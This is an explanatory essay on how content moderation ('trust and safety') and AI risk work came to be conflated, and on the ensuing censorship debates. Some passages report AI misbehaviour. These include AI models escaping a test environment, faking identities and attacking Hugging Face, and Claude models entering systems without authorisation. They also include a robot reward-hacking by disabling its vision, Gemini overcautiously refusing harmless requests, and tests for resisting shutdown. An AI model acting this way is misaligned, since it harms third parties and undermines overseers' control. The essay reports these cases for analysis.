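# "Trust and safety" and "AI safety": how content moderation and AI risk came to be confused

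## What "trust and safety" and "AI safety" meant before they met

"Trust and safety" is the technology industry's name for the teams that set and enforce rules against abuse, fraud and harmful content on an online service. "AI safety" is work to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems. Some people use the phrase for work on nearly any such harm, others only for work on catastrophes that a very advanced AI might cause, including human extinction. The two fields began separately, trust and safety at an online auction house with a fraud problem and AI safety among a small circle of people who worried about machines more intelligent than humans. Both terms later came into use at the companies that make chatbots, and from 2022 onward critics used the overlap to describe AI safety as censorship. How fair that description is depends largely on what people in each field were doing beforehand.

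### From an auction site to social media

In a 1999 press release, eBay introduced SafeHarbor, a "trust and safety program" that offered customer support and easy access to escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. In 2002 the company appointed a former federal prosecutor to run a new team called "Rules, Trust and Safety", which tried to spot fraud before buyers paid sellers. In *Introducing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, Cryst, Grossman and colleagues call eBay a prominent early user of the phrase. By their account, "trust" meant trust among eBay's users and between users and eBay, and "safety" meant keeping users safe, so neither word had much to do with anyone's opinions.

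eBay had not begun with central enforcement. Its founder, Pierre Omidyar, had a libertarian view of the internet and expected users to govern themselves by watching one another. Meg Whitman, who ran the company as it grew, wanted a "well-lit marketplace" under central regulation. Guarna (2026), in *From the virtual community to “Trust and Safety”*, used internal and public company documents from 1995 to 2007 to study how eBay got from one to the other. Guarna's explanation is corporate pressure: a startup was turning into a public multinational. The phrase "trust and safety" helped, because it presented the company's vigilance over its users as protection of those users, and so made central control compatible with the older talk of "community". Other large platforms later took over eBay's practices. If Guarna is right, the suspicion that "safety" can be a polite word for control is much older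 than chatbots, and it has some basis.

At first, the work spread faster than the name "trust and safety." Almost no technology company had a dedicated team before the early 2000s, according to *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*, a history by the Trust & Safety Professional Association. Individual administrators deleted comments and blocked spammers as they saw fit. Danielle Citron, a law professor who advised many of the companies, told Jackson (2025), in *Considering Trust and Safety's Past, Present, and Future*, that in early 2009 Del Harvey and one other person were dealing with spam and abuse at Twitter. Harvey did not call this work trust and safety. The company cared mostly about spam, impersonation and copyright, but Harvey was also seeing a lot of stalking and harassment, and asked Citron for help explaining online stalking to the people in charge.

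American law did not force the companies to do more. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields platforms from most liability for what their users post, and also leaves them free to moderate it. Citron dates the real change to 2014, the year of Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the video game industry, and of the mass posting of celebrities' stolen nude photographs. Advertisers objected to seeing their brands next to rape threats, and money for moderation followed. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist who also spoke to Jackson, likewise describes bad publicity as the trigger, but remembers that employees had often been warning about a problem for a year before a public scandal got them a hearing.

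Citron and Waldman (2026) report in *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* that by the mid-2010s the biggest social media companies had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors working on trust and safety. Facebook expanded this work again after a Russian influence operation used its Pages product to reach more than 100 million Americans, and each of its product teams set up a group to look for ways people might abuse the team's product.

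### What a trust and safety team does

The team first writes a rule. This is hard because a rule against harassment, for example, is of little use until it explains how stalking differs from bullying and gives examples of each. The team then has to find breaches. Users report some, outside organisations and governments flag others, and software catches a large share of the rest. To find known images of child sexual abuse, for instance, a service can compare a digital fingerprint of each upload with those of images already identified, using methods that still find a match after small alterations.

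Moderators, many of them contractors, review what comes in. Hard cases go up to staff, whose work can resemble a court's. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, has described how Twitter's staff agonised over consistency with their own past decisions. If the reviewers find a breach, they can delete the post, close the account, put a warning screen over the post, label it, show it to fewer people or block a single feature. The user may then appeal, though early moderators often didn't allow this. Facebook went furthest in offering appeals when it set up and paid for an independent Oversight Board in 2020.

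Much of what goes through this process is material that few people of any political persuasion would defend, rather than disputed speech. According to TSPA's *Introduction to Trust & Safety*, the early teams dealt with fraud, scams, phishing, spam, trolling and malware. Teams later also dealt with click fraud (false clicks on advertisements), fake product listings and the trade in child sexual abuse material. Cryst and colleagues list child exploitation first among their journal's priorities and misinformation last, with terrorism, hate speech, spam and fraud in between.

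But the list also includes hate speech and misinformation, which the same staff handle with the same tools. American partisans object to this, and so do two free expression scholars writing from Latin America. In *Trust and Safety's Blindspots*, Del Campo and Álvarez Ugarte (2025) argue that the field favours safety over freedom. They say companies forbade far more speech than any law required because broad rules reduced legal risk and because advertisers and mainstream users preferred a bland service. The rules were vague and changed often, and users often had no idea why a post had disappeared. The Inter-American human rights system, by contrast, lets states restrict inflammatory speech only where it is linked to violence or to calls for imminent lawless action. This seems a strong argument about hate speech rules, though human rights law binds states much more firmly than companies. The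 argument has little force against fraud work such as finding stolen credit cards.

The work became a recognised profession late. Its professional association dates from 2020 and now has more than 2,000 members, and its journal dates from 2021. Morale seemed low when members met for their fourth annual conference in July 2025, judging by Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025). Meta, Google and Microsoft had made rolling layoffs, and platforms had dropped rules on hate speech and propaganda. Conservative politicians had long campaigned against content removals, and hardly anyone in the profession would defend the work in public. "The entire point of this industry is that nobody is supposed to see you," said Charlotte Willner, the association's director.

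Observers disagree about how far the profession has retreated. Citron and Waldman think it is turning into a compliance department that produces paperwork for regulators, whereas staff once tried to make the whole service healthier. Jackson (2025), in *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?*, replies that they neglect politics, because the recent harms come from companies that no longer seem to care about the consequences, which too much form-filling does not explain. Allen had no data showing that the layoffs hit trust and safety staff especially hard, except among Meta's user researchers and partnership teams. Workers at the conference told Platformer that their jobs were mostly the same, and that new child safety laws kept them busy with age checks and software to detect grooming. So the clearest retreat has been from moderating contested speech, but NBC also found X flooded with advertisements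 for child abuse material after the company cut ties with the vendor that had helped to detect it.

### How "AI safety" got its name, and then lost ground to "alignment"

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the danger that hypothetical machines far more intelligent than people would end human history. Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for the goal of avoiding that outcome. Early AI safety work did not involve content moderation.

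The phrase "AI safety" came into wider use around 2015. In January of that year the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, and Elon Musk then gave it $10 million for research. The institute chose 37 teams to share about $7 million and publicised the grants under the title *$11M AI safety research program launched*. *Future of Life Institute grant*, a page by the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose partner organisation contributed some of the money, refers to a "nascent field of AI safety research".

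David Krueger, a professor and a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute, gives an account of why the phrase "AI safety" caught on in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a post from late 2025 or early 2026. Krueger belongs to the community that fears human extinction from AI, and describes the adoption of the phrase as an attempt to make that fear respectable by widening the subject to include problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Readers can check this account against Krueger's example, a well-known paper from June 2016.

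Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, by which they meant harm that nobody intended and that a badly designed AI system may cause. They illustrated five kinds of problem with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- It knocks over a vase because that way it finishes faster (a side effect).
- Rewarded for seeing no mess, it switches off its own vision (reward hacking).
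- It cannot ask a human about every object, and so may throw away a phone along with the sweet wrappers (a problem of oversight).
- It experiments with a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration).
- It brings to the office habits that were suited to a factory floor (distributional shift, meaning that conditions differ from those in training).

Offensive text gets a passing mention, as something that a language model might produce through a distributional shift error.

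*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* supports the claim that the meaning of "AI safety" broadened. Amodei and colleagues say that one "need not invoke these extreme scenarios" of superintelligence to discuss accidents, and they distinguish their practical work from that of the "futurist community". The paper gives less support to Krueger's account of the motive. Their stated reason is precision, because talk of extreme scenarios tended to become speculative. Olah (2016) gave the same reason when announcing the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. Amodei and colleagues may also have wanted respectability, but the text isn't enough to establish whether they did.

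The broad sense of "AI safety" did not replace the narrow one, which concerns catastrophic risk. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the narrow sense is as old as the phrase, and they collect many examples of researchers who still use it. They prefer to count any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy. Under that definition, a fair amount of what a trust and safety team worries about counts as AI safety when an AI system is involved.

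People who cared about extinction therefore had a reason to want a word other than "safety". In a 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger noted that "AI alignment" had recently overtaken "AI safety" as the usual name for technical work on the risk of extinction, and was more specific to it. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. Researchers at Yudkowsky's institute were using the word by 2014. Some people preferred it for other reasons. In *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?*, a researcher complained that people heard "safety" as praise for a machine that was harmless and useless.

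The meaning of "alignment" soon broadened as well. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, continued whatever text it was given and did not reliably follow instructions. Getting it to act as if it wanted to follow them was an alignment problem, and solving that problem turned the model into a product. According to Krueger's *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, AI researchers then began to use the word for getting language models to do what people want, a very different goal from preventing extinction. One of them recently told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff." Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

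### The two fields compared

In trust and safety, the harm comes from a person, and the product often works as its designers intended, as when a messaging app delivers a threat to someone's family. In the accidents that Amodei and colleagues had in mind, nobody intends harm, and the system does something its designer did not want. Near the end, their paper lists "Abuse", the use of machine learning to attack or harm people, as a related problem alongside privacy and fairness. In 2016, then, criminal use of AI belonged to a neighbouring field. By 2025 the International AI Safety Report covered malicious use as part of its subject, as *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) notes, and the two fields do overlap on misuse.

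The two fields also face different kinds of failure. Moderators can let a fraud through or delete a legitimate post, and a team that tries harder to avoid one error will usually make more of the other. Both errors are routine at a large service. In AI safety, a failure can be as small as the broken vase, but the field's urgency came from the possibility of people permanently losing control of a powerful system.

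Moderators can reverse many of their mistakes by restoring a post or reopening an account. Some harms can't be undone, such as the release of footage of the 2019 Christchurch massacre, which the killer streamed live on Facebook, but society survives them and learns from them. Krueger worries about handing wide powers to an AI whose values are slightly wrong and then not being able "to get the keys back". If that led to extinction, people would have no chance to correct the mistake.

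This affects how each field can tell whether its work is succeeding. A trust and safety team can count removals and successful appeals, and it can survey users about the harm they have suffered, though these numbers are imperfect and the company chooses which to publish. AI safety researchers can count small accidents and test how a model behaves. But Krueger argues that they cannot yet show that a model which behaves well is trustworthy, and that this "assurance problem" may be harder than alignment itself. Years without a catastrophe do not prove that the systems are safe, because they may not yet be powerful enough to cause one.

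## How chatbot content rules came to be called AI safety

A company that opens a chatbot to the public takes on most of a social network's problems. Some customers use it for spam or fraud, some upload images of child abuse, and reporters look for the chatbot's worst answers. Unlike a social network, the company also has to deal with offending text written by its own product. AI companies hired people from the social platforms to handle these problems and called the work "safety", a word some of their researchers were already using for work on accidents and catastrophes.

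### Trust and safety arrives at OpenAI

Dave Willner started at Facebook in 2008, helping users reset their passwords. According to *Dave Willner*, a short biography from Stanford, he joined the company's original team of moderators and wrote its first systematic content policies. He left Facebook in 2013, built a policy team at Airbnb from 2015, and began consulting for OpenAI in 2021, then became its first head of trust and safety.

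Much of the new job resembled the old one. Willner described it, alongside Todor Markov, an applied safety researcher at OpenAI, on a podcast hosted by members of the Integrity Institute, a group for people who do this kind of work on platforms. Sahar Massachi, the institute's director, wrote up the conversation in *What Does the Trust & Safety Team at OpenAI do?* The team thought about how to make a strange and powerful system behave, but it also had to stop the image generator DALL-E from showing penises on launch day. Massachi decided that the team's members were "integrity workers" like any others, and that AI alignment was integrity work too, since it also involves trade-offs and incentives. So some of the blurring came from the platform side, in a friendly spirit.

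Willner stepped down in July 2023 and stayed on as an adviser. He wanted more time with his young children, as TheWrap's *OpenAI's Head of Trust and Safety Steps Down for Advisory Role* reported. OpenAI then gave up looking for a successor and replaced the division with three teams, according to reporting by The Information that *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* relays:

- Safety Systems dealt with models already in use. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* gives protecting users' privacy and preventing false information as examples.
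- Superalignment worked on how to control AI systems more intelligent than people.
- Preparedness assessed new models for dangerous abilities, up to and including the ability to resist a shutdown.

On this account, a chatbot that made things up and a superintelligence that escaped human control had become two branches of one subject. But it is probably too strong to say that trust and safety was "replaced", because OpenAI was still hiring for it in 2026. One job advertisement, *Trust & Safety Operations Analyst*, describes teams that protect the company and its users from abuse, fraud and scams. In another, OpenAI places Trust & Safety Operations inside its customer support organisation and lists "mitigating catastrophic risks" as part of the team's purpose.

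### Google and Anthropic

Google already had a large trust and safety department and gave it more AI work. In early 2024, the company split up its Responsible Innovation team, an internal AI ethics group of about 30 people. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that 90% of them went to trust and safety. That April, Google announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving the Responsible AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, to be closer to where the models are built.

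Anthropic calls its team Safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the team writes the usage policy for the company's model Claude, advises the people who train it, tests it before release, watches for misuse and closes accounts. Anthropic (2025) reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025. Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million for the second half, and a later update (Anthropic, 2026) reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026.

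| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | about 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | about 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | about 11% |

These numbers are on the scale of a platform's, but Anthropic doesn't break them down by reason, so it's unclear how many people lost an account over something they wrote. The 2025 update mentions only breaches of the usage policy, while the two 2026 updates also mention breaches of the terms of service and of the rule on which countries may use Claude. This wider definition may explain part of the first rise. It can't explain the nearly eightfold jump that followed, though fake accounts opened in bulk might explain some of that. The rise in successful appeals is harder to explain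 in these ways. Either Anthropic made more mistakes or it became more willing to admit them.

Some of the work is the same as a social network's. Anthropic compares uploaded images with databases of known child abuse material, and in the first half of 2026 it sent 15,079 reports to the American clearing house for such material. A classifier that looks for images not already in the databases produced 2,018 of these reports.

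### Who does what in late 2026

OpenAI reorganises its safety staff often, so any description may soon be out of date. It dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, after both the team's leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The criticism, as Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported it, was that the company spent too little computing power on learning to control systems much smarter than people, not that its content rules were lax.

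In May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, board member Zico Kolter described the company's remaining groups. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* lists a safety systems team for guardrails and evaluations, a preparedness team, an alignment team, a model policy team that writes the rules for how models should behave, and others that carry out investigations. Two months later OpenAI put safety and research under one executive, Mia Glaese, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team, which the company denies. It is undisputed that separate leaders now handle biological and cyber risks and report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Users contest bans by writing to an address that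 begins with "trustandsafety", according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026).

At Google the two functions remain separate departments that share a good deal of work. The heads of trust and safety at Google and of responsibility at DeepMind jointly wrote *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026). In August 2026 Google advertised for a trust and safety director for DeepMind's products, whose job would cover abuse prevention and enforcement but also require them to "navigate AI safety issues" (Google, *Director, Trust and Safety, Trusted Experiences, DeepMind*, 2026). The same week, news came out that Google was moving a responsibility team of roughly 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees feared that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks in new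 models. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) calls it an AI safety team in the headline and an AI responsibility team in the summary.

At Anthropic, the Safeguards team combines the most functions. Its staff handle spam, election information, child safety and weapons, and they work with separate teams that train the models.

### Two requests, one set of filters

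Suppose a company's rules forbid both explicit stories and help with biological weapons. One user asks for a sexual story about two adults, and another asks for help making a dangerous pathogen.

Both requests fall under the usage policy, and such policies list very different things side by side. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), for example, lists weapons development, including biological and nuclear weapons, immediately above "illicit activities, goods, or services".

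The company then trains the model to follow the rules, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well with the reward model. If the raters prefer a polite refusal over the story and over the pathogen recipe, the chatbot learns to refuse both through the same process, which doesn't treat catastrophic risks separately.

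Training doesn't always prevent violations, so Anthropic also runs classifiers while the user is chatting. These are versions of Claude that each check for one kind of violation. If a classifier detects a likely violation, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a few cases, stop the answer altogether. One classifier might check for sexual content and another for biological weapons, but the rest of the system would be the same.

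Either user may see a refusal and give up. If the user persists, the company may review the account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how this works for violence. Automated systems flag an account, trained reviewers read the conversation in context, and the company may ban the user, who can appeal. If there is an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

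The two cases differ in ways that neither user sees. For child exploitation or self-harm, Anthropic tests whether Claude's answers comply with the policy. For biological weapons, it also works with governments and private companies to test "uplift", meaning how much the model adds to what a person could do without it. The possible harm from a mistake also differs greatly. An explicit story that gets through may embarrass the company, while a working recipe for a pathogen could kill a great many people, which would justify far more false alarms. But a novelist who gets the first refusal, with "safety" given as the reason, could reasonably think that the word means prudishness.

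### What the filters miss

All of these steps guard against a user who wants something harmful. The imaginary cleaning robot broke the vase even though nobody had asked it for anything harmful. A chatbot could likewise refuse every forbidden request and still pursue a goal its developers never intended.

In 2026, for example, OpenAI models under evaluation broke out of a test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. TNW reports that they coordinated over months, faked identities and planted malware before anyone caught them. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems without authorisation. In such cases there is no customer to refuse and no account to ban. Classifiers might still help, since a company can use them to check a model's actions as well as a user's messages.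 But someone has to guess in advance what a model might do without being asked, which is much harder than recognising an explicit story.

### Do the same people do both jobs?

People who fear extinction from AI have argued about this among themselves, and some think the public confuses AI safety with corporate censorship because the two are nearly the same inside the companies. A chatbot gives the same justification for refusing to write a sexual story as for refusing to help make a pathogen, and similar teams probably used similar techniques to produce both refusals. On this view, a better name won't help, and anyone who wants opponents of censorship to tolerate AI safety must either get safety staff to stop doing content control or show that its benefits outweigh its harms.

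Others replied that this is mistaken about who does the work. Teams worried about existential risk did develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, but mostly different people do the detailed content work. The first side largely accepted this and argued more narrowly that companies have mainly used the practical results of alignment research for content control, whoever does the work. The other side answered that this is true of training on feedback but not of other research, such as attempts to understand a model's inner workings or to have models debate each other so that a human can judge. This defence is weaker than it looks, because that research had few practical uses at the time, and companies might use it for content control too once it had some.

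Judging by the companies' documents, the answer seems to depend on the company. OpenAI has an alignment team and employs trust and safety analysts separately, in customer support, which fits the second view. Anthropic's Safeguards team covers both spam and biological weapons, which fits the first. There is a stronger case that the two fields share methods than that they share staff.

Safety staff at OpenAI have been accused of deliberately conflating protecting the brand with protecting humanity because it brought them influence. A more charitable explanation is that researchers cannot run experiments on a future catastrophe, so they test something small that they can measure now, such as whether a model will refuse a request, and cite the catastrophe as the reason. Both may have happened, but the second would have produced much of the confusion even if nobody intended it.

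### "Woke AI"

The shared label caused the most confusion when the content was political. In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release, Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left it in 2018, tweeted that training AI "to be woke—in other words, lie" was deadly (The Daily Beast, *Why 'Woke' Chatbots Are the New Culture War Battlefields*). The tweet was a kind of safety argument, because it treated political training as a danger in itself.

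In February 2023, users found that ChatGPT would not write a poem praising Donald Trump, saying it could only give neutral answers, but would write one praising Joe Biden (Fortune, 2023). Their complaint was fair, since only the politician had changed, but a content rule may not have been the cause. Kathleen Carley, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Good Morning America that the charge of bias came from a belief that most of the model's training text leaned left. If the text did lean left, a chatbot could be slanted even without any content rules.

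In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of America's founding fathers as Black. Google said it had tuned the image generator to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. It also said the model had become overcautious and was refusing harmless requests. Google's explanation describes a small alignment failure, in which a system applied an instruction where its developers did not want it. Critics saw ideology in the pictures, and both readings can be right, because people at Google chose the goal of diversity and the model then applied it too broadly.

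Google asked some of its trust and safety staff to help with the clean-up by testing Gemini's outputs over a weekend, and a manager sought volunteers for "rapid adversarial testing", according to The Star's *Google trims jobs in trust and safety* (2024). The company was cutting jobs in the same department at the time.

*The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) observed that by then people were treating the choice of which ethnicities an image generator shows as an AI safety issue. Someone who attended a White House advisory committee meeting that March feared that "AI safety" would become a synonym for "woke AI" and that work against biological weapons would suffer as a result. Mike Solana, a venture capital executive and critic of content moderation, called the confusion "purposeful" and thought it helped people preoccupied with diversity.

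Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti nearly the opposite story. She said that academic researchers and trust and safety teams were the first to work out what safe algorithms required, that their definition was always broad, and that the British government later tried to narrow it to the technical problems of future systems. Her account seems right about much of the work but less convincing about the phrase "AI safety", which spread largely through people concerned with accidents and superintelligence. Whichever history is correct, the cases were damaging. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used them against AI safety in general, and in 2025 the US government issued an order against "woke AI".

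Companies now test their chatbots for political slant. Anthropic gives Claude prompts that express opposing viewpoints, compares the answers, and scores them for factuality, comprehensiveness, equivalency and consistency. The test should catch cases like the Trump and Biden poems, where a chatbot answered only one of the two requests. It would be less likely to catch a slant that affected both answers alike, such as a shared assumption about which facts matter. Another limitation is that Anthropic chooses the prompts. Anthropic runs the test before releasing each new model, alongside tests for child exploitation and biological weapons, and publishes all the results in its system cards.

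## How critics came to describe AI safety as censorship

ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022. Two days later the journalist Matt Taibbi began publishing internal documents from Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought that October. By coincidence, the dispute over chatbot rules began while people were already arguing about whether "trust and safety" had been a cover for political censorship. Some people, including Musk, took part in both disputes.

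### The Twitter Files

Musk let Taibbi, Bari Weiss, Michael Shellenberger and several other writers see company emails and chat logs, and they published what they found in long threads on Twitter. Taibbi's first thread covered Twitter's decision in October 2020 to block links to a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop. Staff cited a rule against hacked material, although some of them doubted that it applied, and the company reversed the decision within days. Weiss reported that moderators could limit an account's reach without telling its owner, and that they had put Jay Bhattacharya, a Stanford professor who opposed lockdowns, on a "Trends Blacklist". She also reported that the staff who checked Donald Trump's last tweets in January 2021 saw no incitement in them, but that executives banned him the same day.

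Other threads covered the government's dealings with Twitter. The FBI had sent Twitter lists of accounts that it thought broke the company's rules, and Shellenberger reported that the bureau had paid the company about $3.4 million. Musk and many readers inferred that officials had used a private company to do what the First Amendment forbids them to do themselves.

The documents are good evidence that Twitter's staff applied vague rules unevenly to political speech and hid some of what they did, but they contain much weaker evidence of government direction. Taibbi wrote in the first thread that he had seen no sign of government involvement in the laptop decision, and he reported that Twitter had honoured requests from both the Trump White House and the Biden campaign.

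Twitter's own lawyers later made a similar argument. Trump had sued over his ban and offered the Twitter Files as new evidence that the government was behind it. In June 2023, when Musk already owned the company, Twitter replied that the documents did not show officials forcing the company to act, and that the FBI's money had covered the cost of answering legal demands for user data. Although the lawyers were defending a client and were not neutral, their argument contradicted Musk's own conclusion.

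In Murthy v. Missouri, the Supreme Court did not decide whether government pressure on platforms to remove posts amounted to censorship. Two states and five social media users had sued federal officials over such pressure, much of it concerning posts about COVID-19. A district judge restricted officials' contacts with the platforms, and an appeals court kept a narrower version of the order. In June 2024 the Supreme Court overturned that order by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not shown that the officials had caused the platforms' restrictions or would probably cause more. She noted that the platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had started before much of the pressure. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought the White House had coerced Facebook.

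The majority did not decide whether the pressure was lawful, so the case does not prove that no censorship took place. Two months after the ruling, Mark Zuckerberg wrote to Congress that Biden officials had pressed Meta for months over COVID-19 posts, including satire, though he said the decisions had been Meta's own.

### Andreessen's comparison

Marc Andreessen, who had sat on Facebook's board since 2008, applied the argument to AI in "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay his venture capital firm, a16z, published in June 2023.

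He starts with the motives of people who support AI regulation. Prohibition had sincere supporters, whom he calls Baptists, and supporters who stood to profit, whom he calls bootleggers. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, as when big banks grew even larger after the reforms that followed the 2008 crisis. He says AI regulation has both kinds of supporter, and that people paid to worry about AI are probably bootleggers. But he accepts that he also has to answer their arguments.

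Marc Andreessen discusses five fears about AI, and separates the fear that it will kill everyone from the fear that its harmful output will ruin society. He calls the first a "category error". He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that because it is not alive, it has no goals and no wish to kill anyone. He also asks what observation could prove the fear wrong, and compares the people who hold it to an apocalypse cult. His question about evidence is a good one, but his argument that AI is not alive answers only the fear that it would be malicious. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives an example of harm without malice, in which a cleaning robot breaks a vase.

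He raises censorship only with the second fear, which he sums up as "If the murder robots don't get us, the hate speech and misinformation will." He writes that people afraid of extinction used the term "AI safety", and that people worried about social harms, who have partly taken over the movement, use the newer term "AI alignment".

This gets the history of "alignment" nearly backwards. The word came from researchers worried about extinction, and a month after the essay OpenAI named its team on that problem Superalignment. But Andreessen was right that by 2023 the word also covered training chatbots to refuse certain requests. His question, "Whose human values?", is a fair one for whoever decides what a chatbot will refuse.

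He concedes that any platform will have some speech restrictions, since every country bans some content and nearly everyone wants to keep child pornography and incitement to violence off a service. But once a company has a system for restricting only the worst material, he says, government agencies and activist groups will keep demanding that it restrict more. He calls this slippery slope "an inevitability", based on a decade in social media. He says the same demands are now moving to AI, where they matter more because AI will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world".

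Andreessen's claim that AI will be the control layer for nearly everything is hard to reconcile with his dismissal of extinction risk. If AI runs nearly everything, an AI that does something its owners never intended is a serious problem, whatever anyone thinks about hate speech. Andreessen treats this claim as a reason to fear the people who write the rules, but someone could accept it and also fear losing control of the AI itself.

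### One enemy

In June 2023, Andreessen described the speech police as taking over the vocabulary of people afraid of extinction. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that October put both groups on the same side. Under the heading "The Enemy", he wrote that a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology had been running for six decades under various names. His list begins with "existential risk" and later includes "trust and safety", along with names such as "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management".

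He offered no evidence that these groups had worked together. He said his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people, so perhaps he meant that the groups shared a habit of telling builders to stop. Trust and safety staff and extinction researchers do share that habit, but so do other groups, such as a company's accountants.

In interviews in late 2024, he went further and accused the government itself. In December he told Weiss, who had worked on the Twitter Files and now ran The Free Press, about meetings with Biden administration officials that spring. By his account, they advised him not to fund AI startups because the government planned to let a few large companies run AI under its close control. He said the meetings helped persuade him to endorse Trump.

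Andreessen's account rests on his memory of private conversations, and the administration's published policy was milder. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, but did not limit how many companies could build them. In July 2024, a Commerce Department agency advised against restricting models that anyone can download. An official may still have said what Andreessen remembers, but that would be evidence of a plan to control the industry, not of a plan to censor its output.

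### "Trust & Safety 2.0"

The argument came back in September 2026, after AI agents had caused damage. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should slow down and let outsiders check that they had. He called on every leading company to give a team of outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and of the process that trains them. Amodei suggested METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, for the role, which he compared to that of the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic adopted the plan at once. The evaluators could publish without the company's editorial control, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

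Amodei used "misalignment" to mean conduct like that of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. He was not referring to offensive opinions.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI czar, said, "I think this is becoming a panic," according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks wanted product liability to keep the companies in check and opposed a system of official approval.

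On September 18 the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of testing organisations, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The coalition wanted evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, prompt contact with its board, and protection from retaliation, including funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Companies could redact findings only temporarily and for reasons such as security or privacy.

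Sacks answered the same day in a post on X, *This is Trust & Safety 2.0* (Sacks, 2026), which the conservative forum Free Republic excerpted. He argued that social media companies, with help from left-wing nonprofits, had created trust and safety teams during panics over Russia and COVID-19 to censor conservatives and dissidents. In his account, this continued until Musk exposed it in the Twitter Files. He wrote that the plan now was to "embed unfireable EA minders inside every AI company". "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its donors have paid for much of the research on extinction risk. Sacks predicted that the minders would run to the press whenever they didn't get their way.

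He is wrong about where these teams came from, since eBay had a trust and safety programme in 1999, but he is right that Facebook's effort grew after the Russian influence operation. Three days after he made his case, the Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry, published a longer version of it, *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026).

These criticisms combine three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that the same people are behind both fields, that they hold the same unaccountable power, and that this power will spread in the same way.

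### The same people?

Some people have moved from social media to AI. Dave Willner, for example, went from Facebook to OpenAI. Rumman Chowdhury, who signed the evaluators' letter, led Twitter's machine learning ethics team until the layoffs that followed Musk's purchase.

The Foundation for Freedom Online focuses on Aviv Ovadya, a researcher who in 2021 sent Facebook's Oversight Board ideas for handling Trump's account, including a seven-day delay on posts and review by experts. He also suggested that readers might have to watch instructional material and answer questions about it before seeing posts that broke the rules. In 2023 OpenAI put Ovadya on a committee advising on ten $100,000 grants for experiments in letting the public help set rules for AI, including rules about disputed viewpoints.

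The quiz idea is condescending, and the example does show someone moving from speech rules on social media to speech rules for chatbots. But the foundation also says that Ovadya was describing alternatives to simply banning or restoring Trump's account, and some of them would have let Trump say more than the ban did. And the OpenAI programme was not a plan for embedded evaluators.

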